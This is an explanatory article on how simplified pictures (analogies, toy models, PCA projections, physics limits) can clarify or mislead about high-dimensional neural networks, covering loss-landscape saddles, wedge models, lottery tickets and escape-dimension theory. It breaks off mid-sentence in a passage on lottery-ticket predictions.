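# Using analogies and low-dimensional models to understand high-dimensional learned systems

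## What a simplified picture is, and how many dimensions change things

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A small network may have a few million weights, and the largest language models have trillions. Nobody can read that many numbers one by one, so researchers explain networks using simpler stand-ins, such as a walker going downhill, water freezing, a network with two neurons, or a two-dimensional plot of what happens inside a network. We call any such stand-in a simplified picture.

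Some simplified pictures work well. Someone who thinks of training as a walk downhill in fog, always stepping where the ground drops fastest, understands the core of the method and can correctly predict that very long steps will carry the walker across the valley and up the other side. Others can mislead by leaving out dimensions. A network's internal state may have thousands of coordinates, but a flat plot shows only two. If the states for sentences about cats and sentences about dogs overlap on the plot, the two groups may still be far apart along a coordinate it left out, so the overlap doesn't show that the network can't tell cats from dogs.

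### Training, and the spaces it happens in

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on example data into a single number, low when the answers are good. Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise with each weight, and gradient descent nudges every weight the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

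A list of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Two such spaces are common and easy to confuse. Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so a network is a point in it, and training moves that point along a path. Activation space has one dimension for each number that a layer computes on an input. With the network fixed, each input gives a point in this space. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, parameter space has 8 billion dimensions, and activation space at each layer has 4,096.

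The loss landscape is the surface formed by giving every point of parameter space a height equal to its loss. Its slope is the gradient, and its curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial w_i \partial w_j$. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the curvature is $v^\top H v$, which is positive where the surface curves up and negative where it curves down. With two weights and the loss $x^2 - y^2$, the origin is a saddle point, where the surface is level but curves up along $x$ and down along $y$. For Llama-3.1-8B the Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so in practice people probe it in only a few directions.

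### Four kinds of picture

The downhill walker is an analogy because it maps relations in something familiar onto the network. *The Loss Landscape*, a blog post about this metaphor, pairs latitude and longitude with the weights, altitude with the loss, and the sharpness of the terrain with the Hessian. The match is so close that the post partly retracts the word "metaphor". The analogy leaves out the number of dimensions. A hillside has two horizontal dimensions, which is where the idea of a long hike between impassable mountains comes from. The analogy also hides the fact that, unlike a real hillside, the network has more than one landscape. Training normally computes the loss on a small batch of examples, and the next batch has a slightly different landscape.

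A toy model is a small system, simple enough to understand completely, that is meant to share one mechanism with a larger system. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) gives the predator–prey equations of ecology as an example. Two equations, one for foxes and one for rabbits, are enough to make both populations fluctuate. The equations leave out everything else in the ecosystem, any of which could overwhelm the mechanism in a real forest. *More is the Same* (Kadanoff, 2009) defends such models by appeal to universality: physically different systems often show the same qualitative behaviour, so it makes sense to study the simplest one that does. Physicists have good evidence of this for magnets and fluids, but for neural networks it is a hypothesis that needs checking each time.

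The cat-and-dog plot is a projection, a view that keeps a few directions of the data and discards the rest, as a shadow does. It loses every difference along the discarded directions. A straight projection can move points closer together but never further apart, so two clouds that look separate in the plot are separate in the full data. They may be separate there even if they overlap in the plot.

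Finally, theorists use limits, in which they let some quantity go to infinity because the mathematics gets easier. For instance, they might let the layers of a network become infinitely wide, so that random details average out and the training equations become solvable. A limit leaves out whatever depends on the network's actual size, and you can't work out from the limit alone how close a layer of width 4,096 comes to an infinite one.

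### Two facts about high-dimensional space

The trouble with counting dimensions wrongly is that geometry changes with the count, and it changes a lot.

As the number of dimensions grows, more of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Volume is proportional to the radius to the power $d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so an inner ball with 99% of the radius holds a fraction $0.99^d$ of the volume. In three dimensions that is 97%, which leaves 3% in the outer shell. In 1,000 dimensions the inner ball holds 0.004%, and the shell holds the other 99.996%. More generally, according to lecture slides from UMass, the fraction of the volume deeper than $\epsilon$ below the surface of a ball of radius 1 is at most $e^{-\epsilon d}$.

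Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the first direction lies along an axis, the cosine is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The second direction has $d$ coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$ and the cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, or within about half a degree of perpendicular.

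| Dimensions | Volume in the outer 1% of the radius | Typical cosine of two random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | all but about 2 parts in $10^{44}$ | 0.01 |

Both facts affect how we should read pictures of networks. A cloud of points drawn on paper is thickest in the middle. But if a point has 1,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, it lands about 31.6 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. Practically no point is near the average, so the average of many internal states may not resemble any state that the network ever has. Cosines also have to be read differently, because in 10,000 dimensions even a cosine of 0.1 is ten times what chance typically gives. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in $m$ dimensions grows exponentially with $m$. According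 to the same slides, it is roughly $2^{O(\epsilon^2 m)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the cosine allowed.

These two facts apply to random points and random directions. Training isn't random, and a trained network's weights or states may be concentrated in a small part of the space. The two facts provide a baseline for detecting that concentration.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding this sort of crowding. It identifies the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA projection keeps the first few directions and drops the rest.

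Four points are enough to see it work: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Their average is already zero. (Otherwise one subtracts it first.) The variance of each coordinate is $(4+1+1+4)/4 = 2.5$, and the covariance, the average product of the two coordinates, is $(2+2+2+2)/4 = 2$. PCA arranges these in a matrix and finds its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

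One eigenvector is the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 4.5, and the other is (1, −1), with variance 0.5. A one-dimensional summary along the diagonal therefore keeps 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, of the variance, but it puts (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the same point. If the network's behaviour depended on which coordinate was larger, the summary would lose the information needed to predict that behaviour.

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, imagines three cameras filming a ball on a spring from odd angles. Each camera gives two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers. The ball only moves back and forth along a line, and PCA recovers that one direction. PCA can also be very effective with real data. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, apply it to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component, which represents overall size,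 accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and the second, which represents an aspect of shape, accounts for 16.7%. Plotting the teeth on these two components shows a compact cluster that probably corresponds to a single species.

All this rests on the assumption that large variance means importance, which Shlens calls strong and sometimes incorrect. Variance also depends on the units. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that changing the unit of one measurement changes the components, which is why people often rescale every variable first.

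### Flat spaces and the curved surfaces inside them

PCA can also miss a simple description of data that lie on a curve. In Shlens's example, a person rides a ferris wheel, and one number, the angle of the wheel, gives the person's position completely. But PCA can only find straight directions, and when points are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in the plane has the same variance. PCA therefore returns two components, each with 50% of the variance, and neither is the angle.

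There is more than one correct way to count the dimensions of a dataset. The neuroscientists Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish three. The ambient dimension is the number of things measured. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can label every point, which is one for a ring. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the data occupy, which is two for a flat ring and three or more for a warped one. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines it strictly, as the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curved surface. With noisy data, that would usually equal the ambient dimension, so in practice people count the PCA directions needed to reach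 some share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold, but the count changes with the threshold, so a quoted embedding dimension means little unless the threshold is given too.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, uses the analogy of an article printed on paper and folded into an origami crane. The sheet is two-dimensional, but the crane takes up three dimensions. PCA would show the crane's wings, but it can't unfold the paper to make the text readable. Perich's real example is recordings from more than 100 grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position. PCA found that their activity mostly filled about six dimensions, and within those six it lay on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

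The same thing happens in language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to determine when to start a new one. They averaged the model's internal states for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, and the counts lay along a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, like a number line, but it bends too much to fit along any single direction. A straight-line fit to the internal states still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a good linear fit doesn't show that the model represents the count as a number line, with one direction along which the count increases.

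### Phase transitions

Of the technical terms that come with analogies from physics, "phase transition" is used most loosely. A phase transition is a sudden change in the state of a material. When water is heated at ordinary pressure, its density falls slightly with each degree until, at 100°C, it turns to steam and its density drops by a factor of about 1,600. Density is the order parameter here, the measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, the degree to which the tiny magnets inside it, called spins, line up. If a cold magnet is in a weak field and the field reverses, the magnetization flips in one jump. If the magnet is warmed with no field, the magnetization shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at a definite temperature. Physicists count this as a phase transition too, a continuous one, because the magnet's behaviour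 still changes abruptly at that temperature even though the magnetization doesn't jump.

"Sudden" has a strict meaning here, and Kadanoff's account shows why no finite object satisfies it. Start with a single spin that can point up (+1) or down (−1) in a field of strength $h$, measured relative to the temperature. Its average value is

$$\langle \sigma \rangle = \frac{e^{h} - e^{-h}}{e^{h} + e^{-h}} = \tanh h$$

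which climbs gently from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. Now take the extreme case of $N$ spins locked together so firmly that they always agree. The average becomes $\tanh(Nh)$. With one spin, most of the climb happens between $h = -1$ and $h = 1$. With a thousand it happens between −0.001 and 0.001, and with the $10^{23}$ or so spins in a lump of iron no instrument could tell it from a jump. But for every finite $N$ the curve is smooth, and only in the limit of infinite $N$ does it become a true step. Kadanoff's general argument runs the same way. The thermodynamic properties of a finite system of spins all come from a finite sum of exponentials, such a sum is always smooth, and so is its logarithm.

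Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions are, strictly, an extrapolation by the human mind. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg disagree in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), arguing that large finite systems do have phase transitions. They say these are properly represented as "incipient singularities", changes on their way to becoming infinitely sharp. Both sides accept that the change has to get steeper as the system grows, and for work on networks this matters more than the dispute. Anyone who calls a jump in a network's behaviour a phase transition should therefore be able to name the order parameter and the size that has to grow, such as width or amount of data.

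Many uses of the term "phase transition" are looser than this. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model of 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and report a distinct point in training when its output changes from fragments to whole words. They propose the coherence of the words as an order parameter. The change may well be a real reorganization, but a single model can't show whether it sharpens with size. They also cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues warn that the term is a metaphor in deep learning, because training runs far from the thermal equilibrium assumed in the physical theory.

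### Three questions for any picture

One way to tell whether a picture explains something or merely looks right is to check whether it predicts anything that nobody built into it. A picture drawn to fit a curve will fit that curve whether or not it explains anything. The van der Waals equation, an 1873 description of fluids that adds two rough corrections to the ideal gas law, was never very accurate, but it passed this test. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes applied it to measurements of helium at higher temperatures and pressures, extrapolated to lower temperatures, and learned enough to design the first apparatus that liquefied helium.

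Every number inside a network can be changed, so researchers can test a simplified picture of it more directly than by waiting for a prediction. In an intervention test, the experimenter changes the part of the network that the picture marks as important, or keeps only that part, and checks whether behaviour follows. Gurnee and colleagues did this with their six-dimensional curve. Erasing the directions that hold the character count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. They also took a line of 42 characters and replaced its position on the curve with the average position for other counts, and this alone changed whether the model broke the line.

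Such tests need a control, and the usual one is to erase an equal number of random directions. This control is easy to beat. In a 4,096-dimensional space, six random directions hold on average 6/4,096 of a vector's squared length, about 0.15%, so erasing them should have almost no effect whether or not the simplified picture is accurate. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that directions found by PCA may be used by unrelated features, in which case erasing them does more damage than intended. Their result is convincing because the damage was so specific to line breaks.

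A simplified picture can provide a useful training target without explaining what the training changed. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model represents the numbers involved partly as positions on circles, such as one that repeats every ten numbers. When they trained the model only to make those circles cleaner, with no reward for right answers, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied just the cleaned-up circle positions into the original model, accuracy was only 37.3%, no better than when they copied random directions. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most.

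A simplified picture can also fail without any visible sign. Mean-field theory, a shortcut for studying magnets, replaces each spin's neighbours by their average. With no outside magnetic field, the average spin $m$ then has to satisfy $m = \tanh(Kzm)$, where $K$ is the strength of the coupling relative to temperature and $z$ is the number of neighbours. Whenever $Kz$ exceeds 1, there is a solution with $m$ above zero, so the theory predicts a magnet. This is qualitatively right for spins on a square grid, which have four neighbours each, but wrong for spins along a line, which have two. At any temperature above absolute zero, heat disrupts the alignment somewhere along the line, so it never magnetizes. The equation differs between the two cases only in the value of $z$, so nobody could have found the failure by studying the equation. Finding it took a separate, exact calculation for the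 line, by the physicist Ernest Ising.

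## Hills, valleys and lottery tickets: why large networks train

Large neural networks are easier to train than small ones. Gradient descent usually drives the training loss close to zero when a network has many more weights than its task needs, but often stops well short when the network has barely enough, even though a perfect setting of the weights exists. This is odd, because the larger network has more weights to set correctly. People tend to explain it with a simplified picture, either a ball that may get stuck in a valley or a lottery in which large networks have more tickets.

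### The fear of getting stuck

A ball dropped into a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, but in hilly country it may stop in a hollow halfway up a mountain. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) shows the two cases side by side, and neural networks generally belong to the hilly case. The hollow is a local minimum, a point where every small step leads uphill although much lower ground exists elsewhere.

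Researchers long took this danger seriously. According to Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, fear of local minima motivated methods such as unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data to give ordinary training a better starting point.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that in many dimensions saddle points are a bigger obstacle than hollows. A point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the surface curves up in every direction, and in $N$ dimensions there are $N$ directions to check. If a coin flip decided whether each one curved up or down, the chance of all of them curving up would be $2^{-N}$, which is 1 in 4 for two dimensions and about 1 in $10^{30}$ for a hundred.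 Almost every zero-slope point would then be a saddle, where the surface curves down in at least one direction.

The coin flip is too crude, because the odds depend on height. Dauphin and colleagues used a result about random surfaces by the physicists Bray and Dean. At a zero-slope point on such a surface, the curvatures spread over a range, which shifts towards negative values as the loss rises. Many directions therefore lead down from a point high on the surface, and the whole range lies above zero only near the very bottom. So local minima exist, but nearly all of them have a loss close to the lowest possible, and getting stuck in one does little harm.

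A network's loss landscape isn't a random surface, so "Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization" tested whether the same pattern holds for networks. The experiments used a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photos of ten kinds of object). The search for zero-slope points used Newton's method, which homes in on saddles as readily as on minima. The higher the loss at such a point, the larger the share of downhill directions, just as on random surfaces. But the curvatures didn't quite follow the predicted distribution, because a great many were close to zero, meaning the landscape was nearly flat in those directions.

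Choromanska and colleagues made a related argument from spin glasses, which are magnets whose spins pull on each other with random strengths. In a high-dimensional spin glass, the lowest zero-slope points lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, in layers ordered by their number of downhill directions. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), a review, counts this among the earliest work to suggest that larger networks have simpler landscapes. But the mapping from networks to spin glasses assumes that the weights are independent, which isn't true after training. Choromanska and colleagues could therefore only suggest that networks have qualitatively similar landscapes, which they supported with numerical experiments.

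A ball can leave a saddle, but it may take a long time. Along a direction with curvature $-c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the ball's distance from the saddle by $1 + \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, a displacement of one millionth grows to 1 in about 145 steps. With $c = 0.01$, it takes about 13,800 steps. The loss would look flat during that time, and someone watching it might well conclude that training had found a local minimum.

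### A straight line from start to finish

Goodfellow and colleagues looked for obstacles of either kind in networks that performed well on competitive benchmarks. They took a network's random starting weights $\theta_0$ and its trained weights $\theta_1$, and computed the loss at many points on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the line runs from the untrained network to the trained one. They measured the loss along this line for seven kinds of model, and in nearly all cases it fell the whole way. One image classifier had a single barrier near its starting point, fairly wide but not very tall. One generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but the path it took during training stayed far from it.

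Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a mountain range need not separate a random start from a good solution. They point out that their study included only networks that trained successfully, so it can't rule out that barriers obstruct training in the networks that fail. Training also doesn't follow the line between the start and the solution. The line can't be used as a training method either, because drawing it requires the trained network.

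They also found no evidence that saddle points slowed training, contrary to Dauphin and colleagues. They suspected more ordinary causes, such as a landscape much steeper in some directions than others, and noise from computing the gradient on small batches of data.

They did find a wall in one case. When they trained the same network twice from different random starts and measured the loss along the straight line between the two finished networks, it rose in the middle. That looks like two separate valleys, although a line covers very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

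### How a flat plot turns a saddle into a bowl

Most pictures of loss landscapes plot the loss over two directions in parameter space. The researcher picks directions $\eta$ and $\delta$, often at random, and plots the loss at $\theta^* + \alpha\eta + \beta\delta$ for a range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\theta^*$ is the trained network's parameters. The plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of the landscape.

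At a zero-slope point, the Hessian has $N$ eigenvectors, each with its own curvature $\lambda_i$. Suppose a direction $v$ of length 1 has components $c_i$ along them. The curvature along $v$ is then $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. For a random direction each $c_i^2$ averages $1/N$, so the average curvature is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{tr} H}{N}$$

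where $\operatorname{tr} H$, the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures.

Suppose a saddle in 1,000 dimensions has curvature +1 in 900 directions and −1 in the other 100. The curvature along any direction is $1 - 2b$, where $b$ is the share of its squared length that falls in the 100 downhill directions. For a random direction, $b$ averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the curvature averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The curvature falls to zero only when $b$ reaches 0.5, about 30 standard deviations above its average. A random two-dimensional slice through this point will therefore almost certainly look like a nearly round bowl, even though the surface curves downward in 100 independent directions.

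This can't happen on an ordinary mountain pass. At the saddle point of the surface $x^2 - y^2$, half of all directions lead down, so one is easy to find.

Gradient descent can find downhill directions that a random plot misses, because it follows the slope instead of choosing directions at random. Any displacement along a downhill direction, however small, grows with each step, so the ball can leave a point that every random plot would show as the bottom of a bowl.

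Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, prove the general version. They draw the entries of their random directions from a standard bell curve and don't scale the directions to length 1, so the average curvature is the trace itself instead of the trace divided by $N$. Both curvatures of the average slice equal the trace, so the slice is a bowl if the trace is positive, a dome if it is negative, and flat if it is zero, but never a saddle. Such a plot may therefore look flat because large curvatures of opposite sign cancel, which is a problem for anyone who uses flatness to predict how well a network will do on new data.

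Individual slices through a saddle can still look like saddles if the numbers of upward and downward directions are close enough. Böttcher and Wheeler simulated 10,000 random slices for each of several saddles. With 500 directions up and 500 down, about 70% of the slices looked like saddles. With 800 up and 200 down, practically none did. Even with 1,000 up and 800 down, only about 0.5% did.

They then turned to real networks, including ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights that had learned to label all its training images correctly. A random slice of its loss surface looked like a bowl, but the Hessian's eigenvalues ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9, so training had stopped at a saddle. The same was true of DenseNet-121, which has nearly 7 million weights and whose eigenvalues ranged from −109.1 to 1,937.5.

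Their remedy is to plot along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the most positive and the most negative curvature. This doesn't require the full Hessian, because software can multiply the Hessian by a vector $v$ by differentiating the single number $(\nabla L)^\top v$, and repeated multiplications are enough to find the extreme eigenvectors. The new plot of DenseNet-121 included a point along the downhill direction where the training loss was more than ten times lower. The loss on test images was relatively high there, so this didn't give them a better classifier.

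Plots along Hessian directions have the opposite bias. A point with one slightly negative curvature among millions looks like a saddle, and so does a point with half its curvatures negative. Such a plot can show that a downhill direction exists, but not how many there are.

### A landscape made of wedges

Since slices are unreliable, another approach is to guess the shape of the whole landscape and test the guess. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) proposed that the low-loss regions are intersecting wedges, which are huge, almost flat sheets with slightly fewer dimensions than the full space.

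In their toy model, the space has $D$ dimensions. Each wedge extends without limit along $n$ of the axes and is thin along the other $D - n$, and there is one wedge for every choice of $n$ axes. The loss at a point is its distance to the nearest wedge. This is easy to compute, because it is the square root of the sum of the squares of the $D - n$ coordinates smallest in absolute value.

With $D = 3$ and $n = 2$, the wedges are the three flat planes that each contain two of the axes. The points (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) both have zero loss, but they are on different planes. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (1.5, 2, 1.5), the loss is 1.5. This rise corresponds to the wall Goodfellow and colleagues found between two trained networks. The two valleys are still connected, because the loss stays at zero along the path from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 0) and then to (0, 2, 3).

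Two groups had already found such detours between pairs of real networks in 2018, and Fort and Jastrzebski built their model to fit them, so the detours can't count as evidence for it. They then made a new prediction, that low-loss regions should connect whole sets of trained networks. To search for these connections, they placed flat surfaces at right angles to the region spanned by the trained networks and reduced the loss within each surface. They found connections among up to ten networks at once. The model also predicted, and they observed, that the middle of a connection has more thin directions the more networks it joins, since a point shared by several wedges has to meet the constraints of all of them.

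They also made a prediction about stochastic weight averaging, a technique that averages the weights of several snapshots of a network saved during training. If the learning rate is high enough for the network to jump between wedges, the average should be bad, just as (1.5, 2, 1.5) is bad. On CIFAR-10 the averaged network did worse than a single snapshot at a high learning rate and did well at a low one. This is weaker support than it looks, because completely separate valleys would give the same result. The connections among many networks are better evidence, since separate valleys wouldn't have them.

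The wedge model also reproduces the misleading bowl shape. From a point near a wedge, the loss rises at about the same rate in almost every random direction, so a huge sheet looks like a narrow hole.

Yunis has since studied networks that share the early part of training and then continue separately. If they split late enough, the average of their weights has a lower loss than the individual networks do. The networks are therefore corners of a solid low-loss region. $P$ points can span at most $P - 1$ dimensions, and these regions spanned all of them, with no sign of a limit even for a set of more than 300 small networks. That fits the wedge picture if networks that split late stay on the same wedge, but Yunis argues that the usual theoretical explanations don't account for these connections.

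The wedge model describes a landscape that is easy to navigate, but it doesn't explain why adding weights should produce one. The lottery metaphor seemed to explain this.

### What the lottery ticket experiments found

Researchers have long been able to train a network, delete over 90% of its weights (a step called pruning) and lose almost no accuracy. But training the pruned network from scratch usually gave worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found an exception in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, and reset each remaining weight to its original random value. Then they trained the smaller network from those values.

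One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. They repeated the procedure, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. With 21% of the weights left, the small network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the original. It still matched the original with only 3.6% left. The best small networks taken from larger CIFAR-10 networks learned up to 3.5 times faster than the originals.

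As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. With 21% of the weights left, the network with its original values learned 2.5 times faster than the one with new values and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the starting values mattered as well as the connections. They called the small networks with their original values winning tickets. Their hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that can match it when trained alone.

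"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also offers a conjecture, labelled untested, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. This would explain the advantage of size, but the pruning experiments don't test it. They show that a large network that has already trained successfully contains such a subnetwork, called a winning ticket. They don't show that the large network succeeded because of it.

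Many people stopped making that distinction. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) collected about 40 quotations from papers, blog posts and lecture slides that use the lottery to explain why large networks train. Some present this explanation as an established result. Because they selected quotations that fit, the list can't show how common the mistake is, but it includes a 2024 Wikipedia entry that compares a large network to someone who buys so many tickets that a win is certain.

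### Where the metaphor breaks

In a real lottery, a winning ticket wins whatever other tickets its owner holds. Martinelli and colleagues tested whether this is true of subnetworks. They used a small network with four hidden neurons, the teacher, to generate data, and trained other four-neuron networks, the students, to copy it. A perfect copy exists, so success is unambiguous. Only 7 of 100 random starts produced one. The researchers treated these seven sets of starting weights as winning tickets and put each one inside a larger network, with the extra neurons starting from random values. With one extra neuron, the larger network succeeded in only about 65% of runs.

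In a harsher test on tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 networks, they restored some of the deleted connections and chose their starting values so that the ticket's first gradient pointed as nearly as possible opposite to the direction it would have had alone. They then trained the network normally. Accuracy fell at nearly every level of pruning, but not at the most extreme, where the added weights seem to have helped more than they hurt.

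The lottery also implies a rate of improvement. A network with $m$ hidden neurons contains $\binom{m}{4}$ groups of four: one group when $m = 4$, five when $m = 5$ and 35 when $m = 7$. If a single group fails with probability $p_0$ and the groups are independent tickets, the whole network should fail with probability at most

$$p_0^{\binom{m}{4}}$$

If $p_0$ were 0.9, for example, failure should drop from 90% at four neurons to 2.5% at seven. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width and found that failure did become rarer, but much more slowly than this.

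The groups aren't independent. In a five-neuron network, any two groups of four share three neurons. Even groups with no neurons in common affect each other, because each weight's gradient depends on the error of the whole network's output. For training to succeed, the network needs a good ticket, and all the other weights must end up at values that do no harm. Pruning guarantees this second condition because it deletes weights that training has already brought close to zero.

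### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues propose returning to the ball in the valley and asking how an extra neuron changes the valley. Their answer, Escape Dimensions Theory, relies on a theorem that Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000. A ball resting at the lowest point of a curve drawn on paper can still roll down if the curve is one slice of a surface that falls away in front of or behind the page.

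The mechanism is clearest in a network with one hidden layer, whose output is $\sum_i a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$. Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, $a_i$ is its output weight, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve. Suppose training has stopped at a bad local minimum. Now replace one neuron by two copies with the same input weights $w$, and divide its output weight $a$ between them:

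$$a\,\sigma(w \cdot x) = \gamma a\,\sigma(w \cdot x) + (1-\gamma)\,a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$$

The larger network computes exactly the same thing, and its slope is still zero, for any value of $\gamma$. But it can make a move that the smaller network couldn't. The two copies can shift in opposite directions, one to $w + (1-\gamma)\epsilon u$ and the other to $w - \gamma \epsilon u$, where $u$ is any direction and $\epsilon$ is small. To first order their effects on the output cancel. What remains changes the loss by about

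$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon^2\; a\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e(x)\,\sigma''(w \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)^2\right]$$

where $e(x)$ measures how fast the loss rises with the output on input $x$, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the data.

In the small network, moving the neuron changed the output to first order, and the resulting increase in loss could hold the ball in place. Shifting the copies in opposite directions avoids that increase. If the average is negative for some $u$, moving the copies apart lowers the loss whenever $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If it is positive, a $\gamma$ outside that range reverses the sign, so moving them apart still lowers the loss. Some way of dividing the neuron therefore lets the loss decrease unless the average is zero in every direction. At a perfect solution, $e(x)$ is zero everywhere, so dividing the neuron cannot lower the loss.

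A ball can still rest on some stretches of the line of possible $\gamma$ values if the average has the wrong sign for every $u$. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, and Petzka and Sminchisescu extended it to deeper networks in 2021.

Martinelli and colleagues show how adding a neuron can let a network escape a local minimum. A three-neuron student of a four-neuron teacher got stuck at an error of about $10^{-4}$. They trained it again from the same starting weights, but with one neuron split almost exactly in half. The larger network followed nearly the same path until it came close to where the smaller one had got stuck. There the two copies drifted apart, the loss fell again, and all four neurons converged to the teacher's weights. In another run, a student that went from four neurons to five escaped one minimum but ended in another that was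 better but still imperfect.

They set up these demonstrations so that the larger network would pass close to the old minimum. A large network with ordinary random weights might never go near it. They reply that the path doesn't matter much, because a former minimum that has become a saddle is very unlikely to trap the network. A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only minima inherited from smaller networks, and a larger network could have new minima that trap it.

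The support for those is less direct. Simsek and colleagues (2021) counted the families of zero-slope points that duplicated neurons create. Once a student has about 1.5 times as many neurons as the task requires, the families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddles, and at four times they overwhelmingly outnumber them. But this count doesn't give the probability that training ends in a particular family, and it omits any zero-slope points that don't come from duplication. Training results are consistent with the count, though. When Martinelli and colleagues trained 50 students at each of several widths to copy a 30-neuron digit classifier, wider students reached low loss more often.

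This argument is stronger than the one from random surfaces because it derives the saddles from how networks are built instead of assuming that the landscape is typical. It also explains winning tickets differently. A ticket is a starting point that happens to lie in one of the small network's rare good valleys. The large network finds a solution because its landscape is easier, and pruning then reveals which of the small network's valleys would have led to a similar solution.

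### A better lottery

Defenders of the metaphor can point to a control experiment by Martinelli and colleagues. When they restored the deleted connections of the CIFAR-10 tickets with ordinary random values, instead of values chosen to work against the tickets, the tickets trained as well as they did alone. Real training also starts from random values. Martinelli and colleagues answer that one counterexample refutes a general claim. That is true of a theorem, but an analogy can be useful if it holds most of the time. The four-neuron experiment is harder for defenders to answer, because its extra neurons were also random and about a third of the runs still failed.

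A defender could also count single neurons as the tickets. Pinson (2026) suggests that training is a race between them. The first neuron to learn a feature of the data develops larger output weights, and the loss falls. A lucky start still matters in this account, as Frankle and Carbin's control showed. The analysis assumes that the weights start extremely small and that each neuron keeps responding to the same examples throughout the period of training analyzed.

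Smaller tickets, or fewer of them, also predict more modest gains from size. Martinelli and colleagues worked out two such versions. In one, only groups with no neurons in common count as separate tickets. In the other, each neuron succeeds or fails independently, and the network needs four successes. With a failure rate of 90% at four neurons, chosen only for illustration, the predictions are:

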